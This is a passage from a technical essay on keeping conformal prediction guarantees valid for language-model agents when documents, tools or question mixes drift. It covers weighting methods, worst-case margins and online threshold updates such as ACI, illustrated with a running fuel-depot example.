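Hu and Su used the same questions throughout, so reweighting them leaves the threshold where it was. Even if an operator knew which questions would come with misleading peers, reweighting those questions would not correct their scores. Suppose the answer set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.42, and the model alone gives the correct option 0.55. With the peers present, it gives that option 0.25, so the answer set omits it. The nonconformity score under pressure is 0.75, but the calibration set contains a score of 0.45 because the model was alone when it answered. Reweighting the question changes only how much that 0.45 counts.

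Calibrating on answers that the models gave under the same pressure restored coverage to 90.0 percent. However, the average answer set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, so the guarantee held for a much less informative set. Chen and colleagues found the same tradeoff, but with empty answers instead of larger sets. Both fixes require the operator to collect labelled examples of the new condition beforehand.

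### Small changes with large effects

How different the new cases look is a poor guide to how much coverage is lost. If only the mix of prompts changes, with each kind keeping its own miss rate and none becoming more than ρ times as common, the overall miss rate grows by at most a factor of ρ. *COFT* (2026), a paper on fairness in step-by-step reasoning, reports a test of this limit with the older model LLaMA-2-13B and a coverage target of 90 percent. Coverage was 91 percent on familiar prompts, 88 percent on prompts in a different style and 87 percent on different topics. For the two changed sets, the estimated values of ρ were 1.3 and 1.4, which allow miss rates of up to 13 and 14 percent, and the actual rates were 12 and 13 percent.

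In Hu and Su's experiment, ρ for the questions is 1, yet misses rose 2.6-fold. The limit doesn't apply there because each question's miss rate changed.

Even a change in the settings an operator uses to run a model can make the condition fail. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model fixed and varied quantization and temperature. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature makes the model's probabilities more even when it is high and more extreme when it is low. They ran eight small models at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit weights, using thresholds from that configuration and from eleven others. The table gives average coverage over the models, in percent, for a target of 90.

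| Question set | Same configuration | Other configurations, mean | Other configurations, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2 | 63.9 | 50.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting text into topics) | 90.1 | 86.3 | 82.7 |

A change in temperature can cause this. Suppose there are two options, and at a temperature of 1 the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to the wrong one and 0.25 to the correct one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.90 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.20 would therefore keep the correct option at a temperature of 1 but exclude it at 0.5. The most probable option is the same at both temperatures, so an operator monitoring accuracy would see no change.

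Further training can have a similar effect. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that when developers keep fine-tuning a model without updating the threshold, coverage can collapse before accuracy does. Setting one new threshold for all tasks still left Llama-3 8B's coverage 5.6 points below target, because a shared threshold controls average coverage across tasks, not coverage on each task.

An ordinary software update would not necessarily cause the losses that Doula and Mühlhäuser found. Nine of the eleven other configurations had a different temperature, in some cases four times as high, and most operators can keep that setting fixed. The averages therefore show little about the effect of quantization alone. Results also varied by model. In a comparison averaged over several temperatures, the worst coverage on DBpedia-14 was 22 percent for one model and 89 percent for another. Some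 mismatches raised coverage above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that predicts which changes do the most damage.

The fourth question set, MobileActions, is especially relevant to agents because it consists of requests that a phone assistant must turn into function calls. Average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but the worst choice of calibration settings left six of the eight models below it. This is mild evidence that choosing the right tool is less fragile than answering exam questions, at least when the tools stay the same.

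### Dated documents and live tools

In all these experiments, the researchers made the change themselves. They wrote the peers' opinions, chose the share of false claims or set the temperature. They used small models, mostly under ten billion parameters, and except in the work on claim filtering, the models mostly chose from a short list of options. Other tests of drift also rely on changes made by the researchers. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) used real model outputs but chose the order of the prompts, and the models were GPT-2 and a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters. The model swap in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) and the changes in Opoku and Banahene's stress tests of whole runs, both discussed later, are deliberate too.

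Two studies of related problems measured coverage on data with real dates. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used data from LMArena, a website where chatbots compete in pairs. It calibrated rating intervals on chatbots that had appeared before a cutoff date in May 2025 and tested them on later ones. With a target of 90 percent, average coverage over three such dates was 77.8 percent with one way of computing the ratings and 93.0 percent with another, which also gave narrower intervals. Whether coverage fell below the target therefore depended on how the ratings were computed, though each calibration set contained only 23 to 30 chatbots. Outside language models, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks before and after the arrival of COVID-19 and found drops in coverage that ranged from negligible to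 catastrophic.

In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) used hourly live data on 50 real agents to forecast a composite rating that includes downloads and online sentiment. Their intervals had a coverage target of 80 percent and covered 80.4 percent on average, but only 64.6 percent for the 15 most volatile agents. They also state that coverage stayed at 80 percent for the other 35, which can't be quite right, since the overall average would then be about 75 percent. Because the intervals forecast this rating, their coverage doesn't measure whether an agent's answers or tool calls are correct.

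For documents, the nearest evidence comes from *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models can check whether the references in a bibliography are real. Many of the models wrongly rejected real papers more often when the papers appeared after the models' training data ended. The change was about ten times smaller for two recent Claude models than for Qwen3-235B, even though the Claude models' training data ended only a little later. The study did not involve conformal thresholds, and changing the prompt's wording alone could shift the false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. But if an operator used such a checker to score claims in a claim filter, true claims about new papers would tend to get worse scores than the calibration claims did.

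None of these studies measured coverage as a document collection aged or as vendors updated their tools, and there is no long record of coverage from a deployed system. One reason may be that measuring it would require correct answers for a fresh sample of questions after each change, the same labels an operator would need to set a new threshold. *Re:CAP* (2026), a paper on auditing retrieval in deployed systems, notes that operators of large collections add, edit and withdraw documents continuously, and typically have no labels for which documents are relevant to a query. They have to rely on the final answers, but they cannot tell from these whether the search missed a document or the model misread it.

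## Can old calibration data be adjusted to new conditions?

After a change, an operator usually has many old labeled cases and many new unlabeled questions. If the new conditions bring the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the old labels can still set a valid threshold, as long as each case is weighted by how much more or less common its kind has become. If the same input now has a different correct answer, weights based on the inputs cannot help. An operator can instead add a safety margin that allows for any change up to a stated size. This covers both situations, but the prediction sets quickly grow larger as the stated size increases.

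### Weighting cases by how common they have become

Suppose the fuel depot's calibration set contains 80 questions about stable documents and 20 about documents that had recently changed. Later, the staff ask about the two kinds equally often. The share of questions about stable documents has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, so each of those calibration questions gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Each question about a changed document gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 50, which matches the new mix.

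Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to set a threshold with such weights. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the probability of input x under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. The threshold for a new input x is the smallest score t for which

(total weight of calibration cases with scores up to t) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

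If every weight is 1, this gives the k-th smallest score, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

At α = 0.10, the ordinary threshold leaves nine of the 100 calibration cases above it. If five of these concern stable documents and four concern changed ones, the estimated miss rate under the new mix is half of 5/80 plus half of 4/20, or about 13 percent. For a new question about a changed document, the total weight is 102.5, so at most 10.25 may lie above the threshold. The new question accounts for 2.5 of this, because its score is unknown and the method treats it as infinite. The calibration cases above the threshold can therefore weigh at most 7.75, but the nine cases weigh 13.1, so the threshold has to rise. It could rise until only four stable cases and two changed ones remain above it, with a total weight of 7.5.

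The proof changes only one step of the original argument. Suppose we know all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one, whereas under covariate shift the probability is proportional to the case's weight, so weighted ranks replace ordinary ranks. Coverage is again at least 1 − α if the weights are correct and the relation between input and correct outcome hasn't changed. The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, which cancels out.

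With just two kinds of question, the depot could also set a separate threshold for each, which would be valid for any mix. Weights are more useful when inputs differ in too many ways to sort into groups. (Later sections return to weights for whole runs and for drift that an agent causes itself.)

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, resampled so that the test inputs differed from the calibration inputs. With a coverage target of 90 percent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of cases on average. Coverage was 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated ones.

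### Effective sample size and poor overlap

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative, because a few cases have a large influence on the threshold. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information. A common approximation is

(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²).

At the depot, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5² = 156.25, so the 100 cases have an effective sample size of 100²/156.25 = 64. With 64 cases instead of 100, the standard deviation of the true miss rate across calibration sets rises from about 3.0 to 3.6 percentage points. In the wing test, Tibshirani and colleagues found that weighting made coverage vary more from trial to trial, and that the smaller effective sample size explained the whole increase.

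A drop from 100 to 64 is tolerable, but the drop can be much larger. If only one of the 100 calibration cases had concerned a changed document, its weight would be 50 and the effective sample size would be about 4. A new question about a changed document would also have a weight of 50, which is a third of the total weight of 150. Since this is more than 10 percent, no finite threshold satisfies the formula, and the answer set has to contain every possible answer.

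At α = 0.10, this happens whenever the new input weighs more than a ninth of all the calibration cases combined. With 100 cases, it happens for kinds of questions that have become more than about eleven times as common. Statisticians call this poor overlap. If a kind of question was impossible under the old conditions, its likelihood ratio is infinite and the method doesn't apply.

### Weighting by age

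Sometimes nobody knows which inputs have become more common, only that conditions have been drifting. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the operator choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example according to each case's age. The new case has a weight of 1. Dividing each calibration weight wᵢ by the total w₁ + … + wₙ + 1 gives the normalised weight w̃ᵢ, and

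coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ).

Each dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the full list of n + 1 scores before and after case i and the new case trade places. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Under exchangeability, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the weights cause no loss of coverage. When the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

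This bound explains why recent cases should count more. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each case and there are 2,000 independent calibration cases. With equal weights, the bound limits the loss of coverage to 20 percentage points, because the average case is a thousand steps old. If each case has 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, the limit falls to 2 points. However, this weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 199, and a longer record would not meaningfully increase it.

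Weighting by age works less well after a sudden change. If k labelled cases have arrived since the change, coverage can fall by at most 0.99ᵏ, which is about 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. An operator who knows the date of the change can do better by dropping the cases from before it.

Barber and colleagues tried these weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. They raised coverage from 85.2 to 89.0 percent, against a target of 90 percent, and made the prediction intervals about 7 percent wider. In a simulation of gradual drift, the weights raised coverage from 83.8 to 88.8 percent.

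An operator can choose the weights with only a rough idea of the drift, but can't use the bound to calculate how much coverage a particular system still loses. The distances in the bound depend on the scores of correct answers under the new conditions, which the operator doesn't know.

Knowing which cases a change affects can give a tighter bound on coverage. Suppose only the gauge has changed, and 15 percent of the depot's questions still need it. Then no event's probability has changed by more than 0.15. If the cases are independent and the threshold was calibrated before the change, coverage is at least 90 − 15 = 75 percent. The general bound, with its factor of two, guarantees only about 60 percent. In the earlier example, where the agent missed every gauge question, coverage was 76.5 percent.

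Weighting calibration data by age requires labelled cases from after the change, while weighting it by likelihood ratios requires only unlabelled inputs. Likelihood ratios are therefore attractive for an agent whose answers are rarely checked, if the ratios can be estimated.

### Estimating the weights from text

The usual way to estimate a likelihood ratio is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to the ratio. Even on the wing data, which had only five input variables, a random forest classifier sometimes gave an input a p of 1, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues prevented this by keeping p between 0.01 and 0.99.

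Text makes the problem much harder. A program can turn a passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. With so many numbers, a classifier may separate old texts from new ones almost perfectly, even when the difference is unrelated to the model's mistakes. The weights then become extreme, and only a few calibration cases have much effect on the result. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* that errors in estimated ratios lead to errors in coverage.

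This method fits a threshold that varies with the input, without estimating the ratio for each input. It penalizes thresholds that stray too far from a multiple of the ratio. Once multiplied out, the terms that matter in the penalty are averages over old inputs and averages over new inputs, which are much easier to estimate than a function of hundreds of variables. The method did better than earlier ones on crime statistics and images, but these results don't show how well it would work on an agent's text.

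Another option is to weight the old data by the cause of the shift, if that cause is simple. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of genetic data in which only the mix of ancestries has changed. If people of each ancestry have the same distribution of genes as before, the weights depend on ancestry alone. The depot's weights of 0.625 and 2.5 likewise depend only on whether a document had recently changed. The method is valid only if the questions within each group are still like the old ones.

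In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on the embeddings of old questions and a batch of unlabelled questions from the new domain. They use it to weight each calibration case by the estimated ratio of its likelihood in the new domain to its likelihood in the old one. They also replace the new question's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives one threshold for the whole batch and stops an unusual question from making its own answer set infinite.

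Replacing the weight cannot make up for missing calibration data. In the example with a single changed document, the largest calibration weight is already 50, so the answer set still contains every possible answer. Lin and colleagues show that the share of weight placed at infinity is at least 1/(effective sample size + 1). With a 90 percent target, the method therefore needs an effective sample size of at least nine to rule out any answer, the same minimum as ordinary conformal prediction. Replacing the weight also gives up the exact guarantee, and the new bound again includes total variation distances that the operator can't measure.

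The weighted method was evaluated on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. The experiment covered all 272 such pairs among 17 subjects, with 16 open-weight models. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction missed its 90 percent coverage target in more than half of the pairs. The weighted method raised the median coverage of every model and made severe shortfalls less common, although some pairs still fell short. Its answer sets were modestly larger.

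The weights seem to carry some information about the shift. Larger sets would raise coverage even if the weights were meaningless, but coverage rose most in the pairs where the ordinary method had done worst and changed little where it had already met its target. Lin and colleagues compared their method mainly with ordinary conformal prediction, so it is less clear how their method ranks among those designed for drift.

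### Following a stream of questions without labels

Lin and colleagues need a batch of new questions before they can set a threshold. A deployed agent receives questions one at a time, and their mix may keep changing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, adapted the claim filter of Mohri and Hashimoto to this situation. (They are a different team from Hu and Su.) The operator labels a calibration set once, and CoFact then repeats four steps:

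1. A question arrives and the model writes an answer.
2. An estimator assigns a likelihood ratio to the new question and answer, and to each calibration case.
3. The claim filter runs as usual, but with a weighted threshold.
4. The estimator learns from the new question and answer, without being told which claims were true.

It is hard to decide how far back the estimator should look. The last ten questions reflect the current mix but are too few for a good estimate, while the last thousand may be out of date. CoFact runs several estimators side by side, restarting one after every question, another after every 2 questions, another after every 4, and so on. It averages their estimates, giving more weight to the estimators that have recently been better at distinguishing current cases from calibration cases, so the operator doesn't have to guess in advance how fast the mix will change.

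CoFact's guarantee requires that any given question and answer be as likely to contain false claims under the new conditions as under the old ones. The ratio of new to old frequency must stay below some fixed limit for every combination of question and answer. The logarithm of the true ratio must also be a linear function of the features that the estimator uses, and the estimated weights must not all shrink towards zero.

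The guarantee covers the average error rate over T questions. Let n be the number of calibration cases and V the total change in the mix, summed over consecutive questions. According to the theorem, the average error rate differs from α by an amount on the order of max((V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T) + 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof in the appendix supports only the weaker rate (V/T)^(1/3). If V/T is 0.001, the stated rate gives 0.01 and the proven one gives 0.1. Both numbers leave out unknown constants, so they aren't actual error margins, but they show how much more slowly the proven bound shrinks. Under either rate, the bound goes to zero only if the average change per question does. Hu and colleagues also note that the guarantee may not hold over shorter periods, so the method can perform badly for a week even when its long-run average is good.

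Two of the tests simulated drift by resampling existing data over 2,000 steps. Long answers gradually became more common in MedLFQA, a set of medical questions, and people with less-viewed Wikipedia pages gradually became more common in WikiData, a set of short biographies. The table shows average results in percent for a target of 90%, with factuality defined as before.

| Method | MedLFQA, factuality | MedLFQA, claims kept | WikiData, factuality | WikiData, claims kept |
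|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim filter | 81.1 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Filter with guarantees for groups | 94.0 | 38.9 | 72.4 | 91.0 |
| Fixed weights, estimated from all test questions | 84.9 | 85.6 | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| CoFact | 89.5 | 71.5 | 89.6 | 74.8 |

On the medical questions, CoFact removed most of the shortfall, but the share of claims discarded rose from about 9 to 28 percent. On the biographies, the ordinary filter was already close to the target, so CoFact had little room to improve on it.

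The fixed weights did worse than CoFact on MedLFQA, even though they came from all the test questions at once, which no deployed system could see in advance. Hu and colleagues also ran a test in which the mix changed once and then stayed the same. CoFact reached 90.4 percent there, and the fixed weights reached 85.9 percent. At least part of CoFact's advantage must therefore come from how it estimates the ratio, not from keeping up with a changing mix.

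Resampling also ensured that the most important assumption held, because every answer kept its original labels. For a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues built WildChat+ from 1,450 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close to it after about 150, while the ordinary filter remained below it. This is one of the few tests of a claim filter on prompts in their real order. But the team labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia passages it had retrieved for the purpose, so the test covers changes in the questions but not facts that go out of date.

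### A margin for the worst case

An operator can assume a limit on the size of the change, instead of estimating the change itself, and prepare for the worst change within that limit. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) did this early on for systems that retrieve examples before writing. It measured the change by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The calculation multiplies each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions, takes the square root of each product and adds up the results. The distance is the square root of one minus this sum.

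Let R be the average loss on the calibration set, V its variance and ρ the largest distance the operator wants to allow for. Apart from terms that shrink as the calibration set grows, the risk under the new conditions is at most about

R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²)√V.

If a system fails in 10 percent of calibration cases and each failure has a loss of 1, V is 0.09. Under the formula, the risk could then be as high as 20 percent at a distance of 0.1 and 33 percent at 0.2. To keep the risk below 10 percent after the change, the operator would need a calibration risk of about 3 percent for a distance of 0.1 and about 0.14 percent, or one failure in 700 cases, for a distance of 0.2.

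A distance of 0.2 is not large. When the depot's questions go from 80 percent stable documents to half and half, the distance is about 0.23. At that distance, the worst-case margin allows the risk to grow from 10 to 37 percent, although the estimated miss rate in the example above rose only from 9 to about 13 percent. The margin is wider because it has to allow for a shift towards exactly those cases in which the system fails, whereas weighting takes into account that the mix has shifted towards changed documents.

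Kang and colleagues tested the bound on four text-generation datasets with the older model Llama-2-7b. It held, grew roughly in line with the distance, and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. They produced the changes by reweighting existing samples, so the distance was known. Their loss measured how much an answer's wording differed from a reference text, not whether the answer was true.

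The theorem covers changes in the correct answers as well as covariate shift, as long as the distance stays within the limit. But choosing ρ is still a judgement about what might happen.

### The outdated manual, the new ranking and the gauge

When the fill limit changes but the manual doesn't, a classifier can't distinguish old cases from new ones, so every weight stays near 1 and the threshold barely moves. CoFact would also fail, because it assumes that the same answer is as likely to be true as before. Weighting by age would help once the calibration set contained labelled questions about the new limit.

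Reweighting is more promising for the new search ranking. Suppose the agent read a page about the wrong tank in 2 of the 100 calibration cases and now does so in 20 percent of cases. If the weights take the retrieved text into account, those two cases get a weight of 10 each and the others about 0.82. The effective sample size is then 38. The weighted threshold is valid if the relation between the text and the correct answer is unchanged, but it depends heavily on those two cases. When the agent reads the wrong page for a new question, both must lie below the threshold and at most one other case may lie above it, so the answer set will probably be large.

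The embedding may not help even if it includes the retrieved text. Pages about tank 3 and tank 8 can be almost identical except for one digit and a few limits, so their embeddings may be nearly the same even though that digit determines whether the model's answer is right. Lin and colleagues can state their bound in terms of distances between embeddings only if similar embeddings lead to similar scores, and these two pages would violate that condition. Simply checking whether the tank number in the question matches the one on the page could give better weights than a general-purpose embedding.

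The gauge's switch from litres to gallons could make the weights misleading. Low readings would become more common, so a classifier would give more weight to old cases with low readings. In those cases the tanks really were low, and the agent's answers were mostly right. The weighted threshold might therefore stay at 0.80 or even fall, while the correct answer of 5,000 litres has a score of 0.98. More unlabelled readings would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but would not correct this error.

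A worst-case margin can cover the new gauge in principle. If 15 percent of questions need the gauge, and none of their correct answers was ever paired with those inputs before, the Hellinger distance is about 0.39. For a system with a calibration risk of 10 percent, the formula then gives an upper bound of 62 percent on the risk, while the actual miss rate in the earlier example was 23.5 percent. Few operators would find that guarantee useful, and they would have to choose the distance before knowing about the update.

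Labelled readings from after the update would correct the threshold with much smaller drawbacks. If the operator weights cases by age with a factor of 0.99, as in the example, the old cases still carry more than a third of the weight after 100 new ones. If the operator knows the date of the update, it is faster to drop the old gauge cases and calibrate the gauge questions separately.

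## Can the threshold be corrected from errors as they occur?

If the depot learns after each question whether the answer set contained the correct answer, it can make later sets larger after a miss and smaller after a hit, which responds to drift without modelling it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a method whose long-run miss rate approaches the target on any sequence of cases, however the documents, tools or questions change. The guarantee covers only the average, and useless answer sets can also satisfy it. The method also needs timely and truthful feedback, which the next section examines.

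### One correction after every case

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces the fixed miss rate α in the threshold calculation with a working rate αₜ that changes from case to case. For case t, the threshold is the lowest score that at least a share 1 − αₜ of the calibration scores do not exceed. Let errₜ be 1 if the answer set misses the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

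where γ is the step size, or learning rate. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. A lower αₜ means a higher threshold and larger answer sets. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, and above 1 it is empty. The operator can keep the original calibration scores or replace them with recent ones, and the guarantee holds either way.

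### Why the average comes out right

When we add up the first T updates, the intermediate values cancel and leave

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The miss rate can therefore be far from α only if the working rate has moved a long way, and there is a limit to how far it can move. Once αₜ is below 0, the set contains everything, so the next case can't be a miss and αₜ rises again. Each step is smaller than γ, so αₜ never falls below −γ. By the same argument it never rises above 1 + γ. The difference between the miss rate and α is thus at most

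(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

which is the bound that Gibbs and Candès prove. With α₁ = α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, it is about 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000. With γ = 0.05 it is already 0.019 after 1,000 cases.

The margin of 0.18 around the target of 0.10 is wide because it allows for αₜ rising from 0.10 to just above 1, which happens when there are too few misses and is harmless. Too many misses push αₜ down, and it can fall by at most 0.105. The number of misses can therefore exceed αT by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the stream is. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate is at most 12.1 percent. With γ = 0.05, the excess is at most three misses.

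This argument uses only arithmetic, with no assumptions about probabilities, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the cases. It does require that the answer set can grow to include every possible answer. An operator who caps set size loses the guarantee, and an agent that must always commit to one answer needs an equivalent of the full set, such as handing the case to a person.

### The gauge update, case by case

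Suppose the depot runs ACI separately for gauge questions, with 1,000 calibration scores, of which 27 are 0.98 or higher. After the switch to gallons, the correct answer to every gauge question scores 0.98, so the answer set contains it only when αₜ is below 0.027. The table shows the working rate from the first question after the update onward.

| Question after the update | αₜ with γ = 0.005 | Result | αₜ with γ = 0.05 | Result |
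|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | miss | 0.100 | miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | miss | 0.055 | miss |
| 3 | 0.0910 | miss | 0.010 | hit |
| 6 | 0.0775 | miss | 0.025 | hit |
| 7 | 0.0730 | miss | 0.030 | miss |
| 8 | 0.0685 | miss | −0.015 | hit, set contains everything |
| 17 | 0.0280 | miss | 0.030 | miss |
| 18 | 0.0235 | hit | −0.015 | hit, set contains everything |

With the small step, the agent misses seventeen questions in a row. After that, αₜ stays between 0.0225 and 0.027, and the agent misses one question in ten. With the large step, it recovers after two misses but then overshoots. From question 8 onwards, it repeats a cycle of ten questions in which three answer sets contain every possible answer and one set misses. Both versions reach the 10 percent target, but neither corrects the agent's error about gallons. Their answer sets include "5,000 litres" because they admit every candidate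 with a probability of at least 0.02, and the agent still gives "1,321 litres" the highest probability.

A large step makes the miss probability fluctuate more, even when the scores are stable. If they are stable and the calibration set is large, the true miss probability at any moment is roughly αₜ, which moves after each hit or miss. The standard deviation of αₜ around the target is about 1.5 percentage points with γ = 0.005 and nearly 5 points with γ = 0.05.

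A single αₜ for all questions would do much worse on questions that need the gauge. Suppose 15 percent of questions need it and the others keep their old scores. With γ = 0.005, αₜ takes about 145 questions to fall to 0.027, and the agent misses all of the roughly 22 gauge questions among them. After that, αₜ stays near 0.027 and the overall miss rate is 10 percent, but the agent misses about half of the gauge questions and fewer than 3 percent of the others. The answer sets for those other questions are now much larger than they need to be.

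Gibbs and Candès derive a rule for choosing γ under simplifying assumptions, including a fixed score function. Their bound on the error at a single step is smallest when γ is the square root of twice the average change per case in the ideal working rate. By this rule, γ = 0.005 suits a drift of 0.0000125 per case, and γ = 0.05 suits a drift a hundred times faster. No operator knows the drift in advance, and no single γ suits a tool that stays the same for months and then changes overnight.

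Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in both of their tests. In the first, ACI predicted the volatility of stock prices, and its coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90 percent, varying about as much as chance alone would produce. A fixed threshold failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. In the second, ACI predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties, arranged by time zone from east to west. Coverage with a fixed threshold dropped when the time zone changed, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90 percent. ACI's coverage also depended on the choice of score, and it swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the error in predicted volatility by its expected size.

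### Running several step sizes together

One way to avoid choosing γ is to run ACI with several values and combine the results. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) did this with a method called AgACI. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) proposed DtACI, a version that discounts past performance faster. It runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and uses a weighted average of their working rates. After each case, the copies that did well gain weight. The method also returns a little weight to all eight, so a step size that was useless for months can receive most of the weight soon after an abrupt change.

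DtACI compares the copies by their pinball loss. A threshold that is too low by d, measured in score units, has a loss of (1 − α)d, and one that is too high by d has a loss of αd. At a 90 percent target, a threshold that is too low therefore has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. The fixed threshold with the lowest total loss is the one that covers about 90 percent of the cases. A method's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold, chosen in hindsight.

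Gibbs and Candès simulated a stream with small shifts, then large ones, then small ones again. AgACI was slow to raise its step size in the second phase and never lowered it in the third, because it gives old cases as much influence as new ones. DtACI adjusted in both phases. It was slightly worse on stable data, since its step size never reaches zero. Its long-run miss rate can also be slightly off target unless its tuning parameters shrink over time, though the bias was negligible in their examples. A bigger problem for an agent may be that DtACI needs the correct answer's score to work out whether each of the eight sets would have contained that answer, whereas ACI needs only to know whether the set it returned was a miss.

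DtACI's bound applies to time windows whose length the operator chooses (500 cases in the experiments). *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removes this choice. Its method starts a new copy at every step and gives each a limited lifetime, on a doubling schedule like the one CoFact uses for its estimators. Only a few copies run at any time, but some are always recent. Over windows of every length k at once, regret grows no faster than about the square root of k, so the average regret per case shrinks as the window gets longer. In tests on time series and altered images, coverage over short windows was better than with earlier methods, and the sets were smaller. The guarantee is about loss, though, and doesn't limit the number of misses in each window.

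### Adjusting the threshold directly

ACI changes the threshold indirectly, through αₜ. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) add η(errₜ − α) directly to the threshold, where η is a step size on the scale of the scores. In their comparison on daily Amazon stock prices, ACI's coverage fluctuated around the 90 percent target when γ was 0.005. It stayed very close to the target when γ was 0.1, but only because ACI frequently returned infinite intervals. The direct method achieved similarly tight coverage with much milder corrections. This advantage is largest for numerical predictions with no upper limit, whereas the depot's scores cannot exceed 1 and a threshold of 1 already admits every candidate.

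The direct update is the proportional (P) part of a PID controller, which engineers use to keep a quantity such as temperature at a set level. This part corrects the threshold in proportion to the latest error. The integral (I) part adds a correction based on all the errors so far, which here grows steeply when misses accumulate. The derivative (D) part normally responds to the error's current rate of change, but Angelopoulos and his co-authors replace it with a second model that forecasts the next scores. Long-run coverage holds whatever that model predicts, as long as its forecasts stay within the same range as the scores.

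In a test on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80 percent, the full controller's intervals missed three times during a ten-week stretch of the winter wave of 2020–21, while the official forecast's missed eight times. The second model had learned from errors in other states, where the wave arrived at about the same time. An agent's operator could benefit similarly if several sites used the same tool and one received the update first. When the scores have no predictable pattern, the second model's forecasts only add noise. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers with different settings, because one fixed configuration can't suit every period.

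All these fixed-step rules keep moving the threshold even when the data are stable. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that when the data are independent draws from one distribution and the step is fixed, the coverage probability returns to 0 and to 1 infinitely often, though this may be extremely rare if the step is small. If the step shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t, the threshold settles at the correct value.

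Shrinking the step over time weakens the guarantee for unstable data. For scores between 0 and 1, a fixed step of 0.05 keeps the miss rate within 0.021 of the target after 1,000 cases and 0.002 after 10,000. If the step starts at 1 and shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.6), the limits are 0.126 and 0.050. The threshold also recovers slowly late in the stream. After 10,000 cases the step is only 0.004, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.98 would take about fifty misses in a row. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates therefore let the operator reset the step to a larger value when the data seem to have shifted. Long-run coverage still holds if such resets are rare and the steps don't become too small between them. The operator still has to notice the shift, for instance with the alarms described in a later section.

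### Useless sets can meet the target

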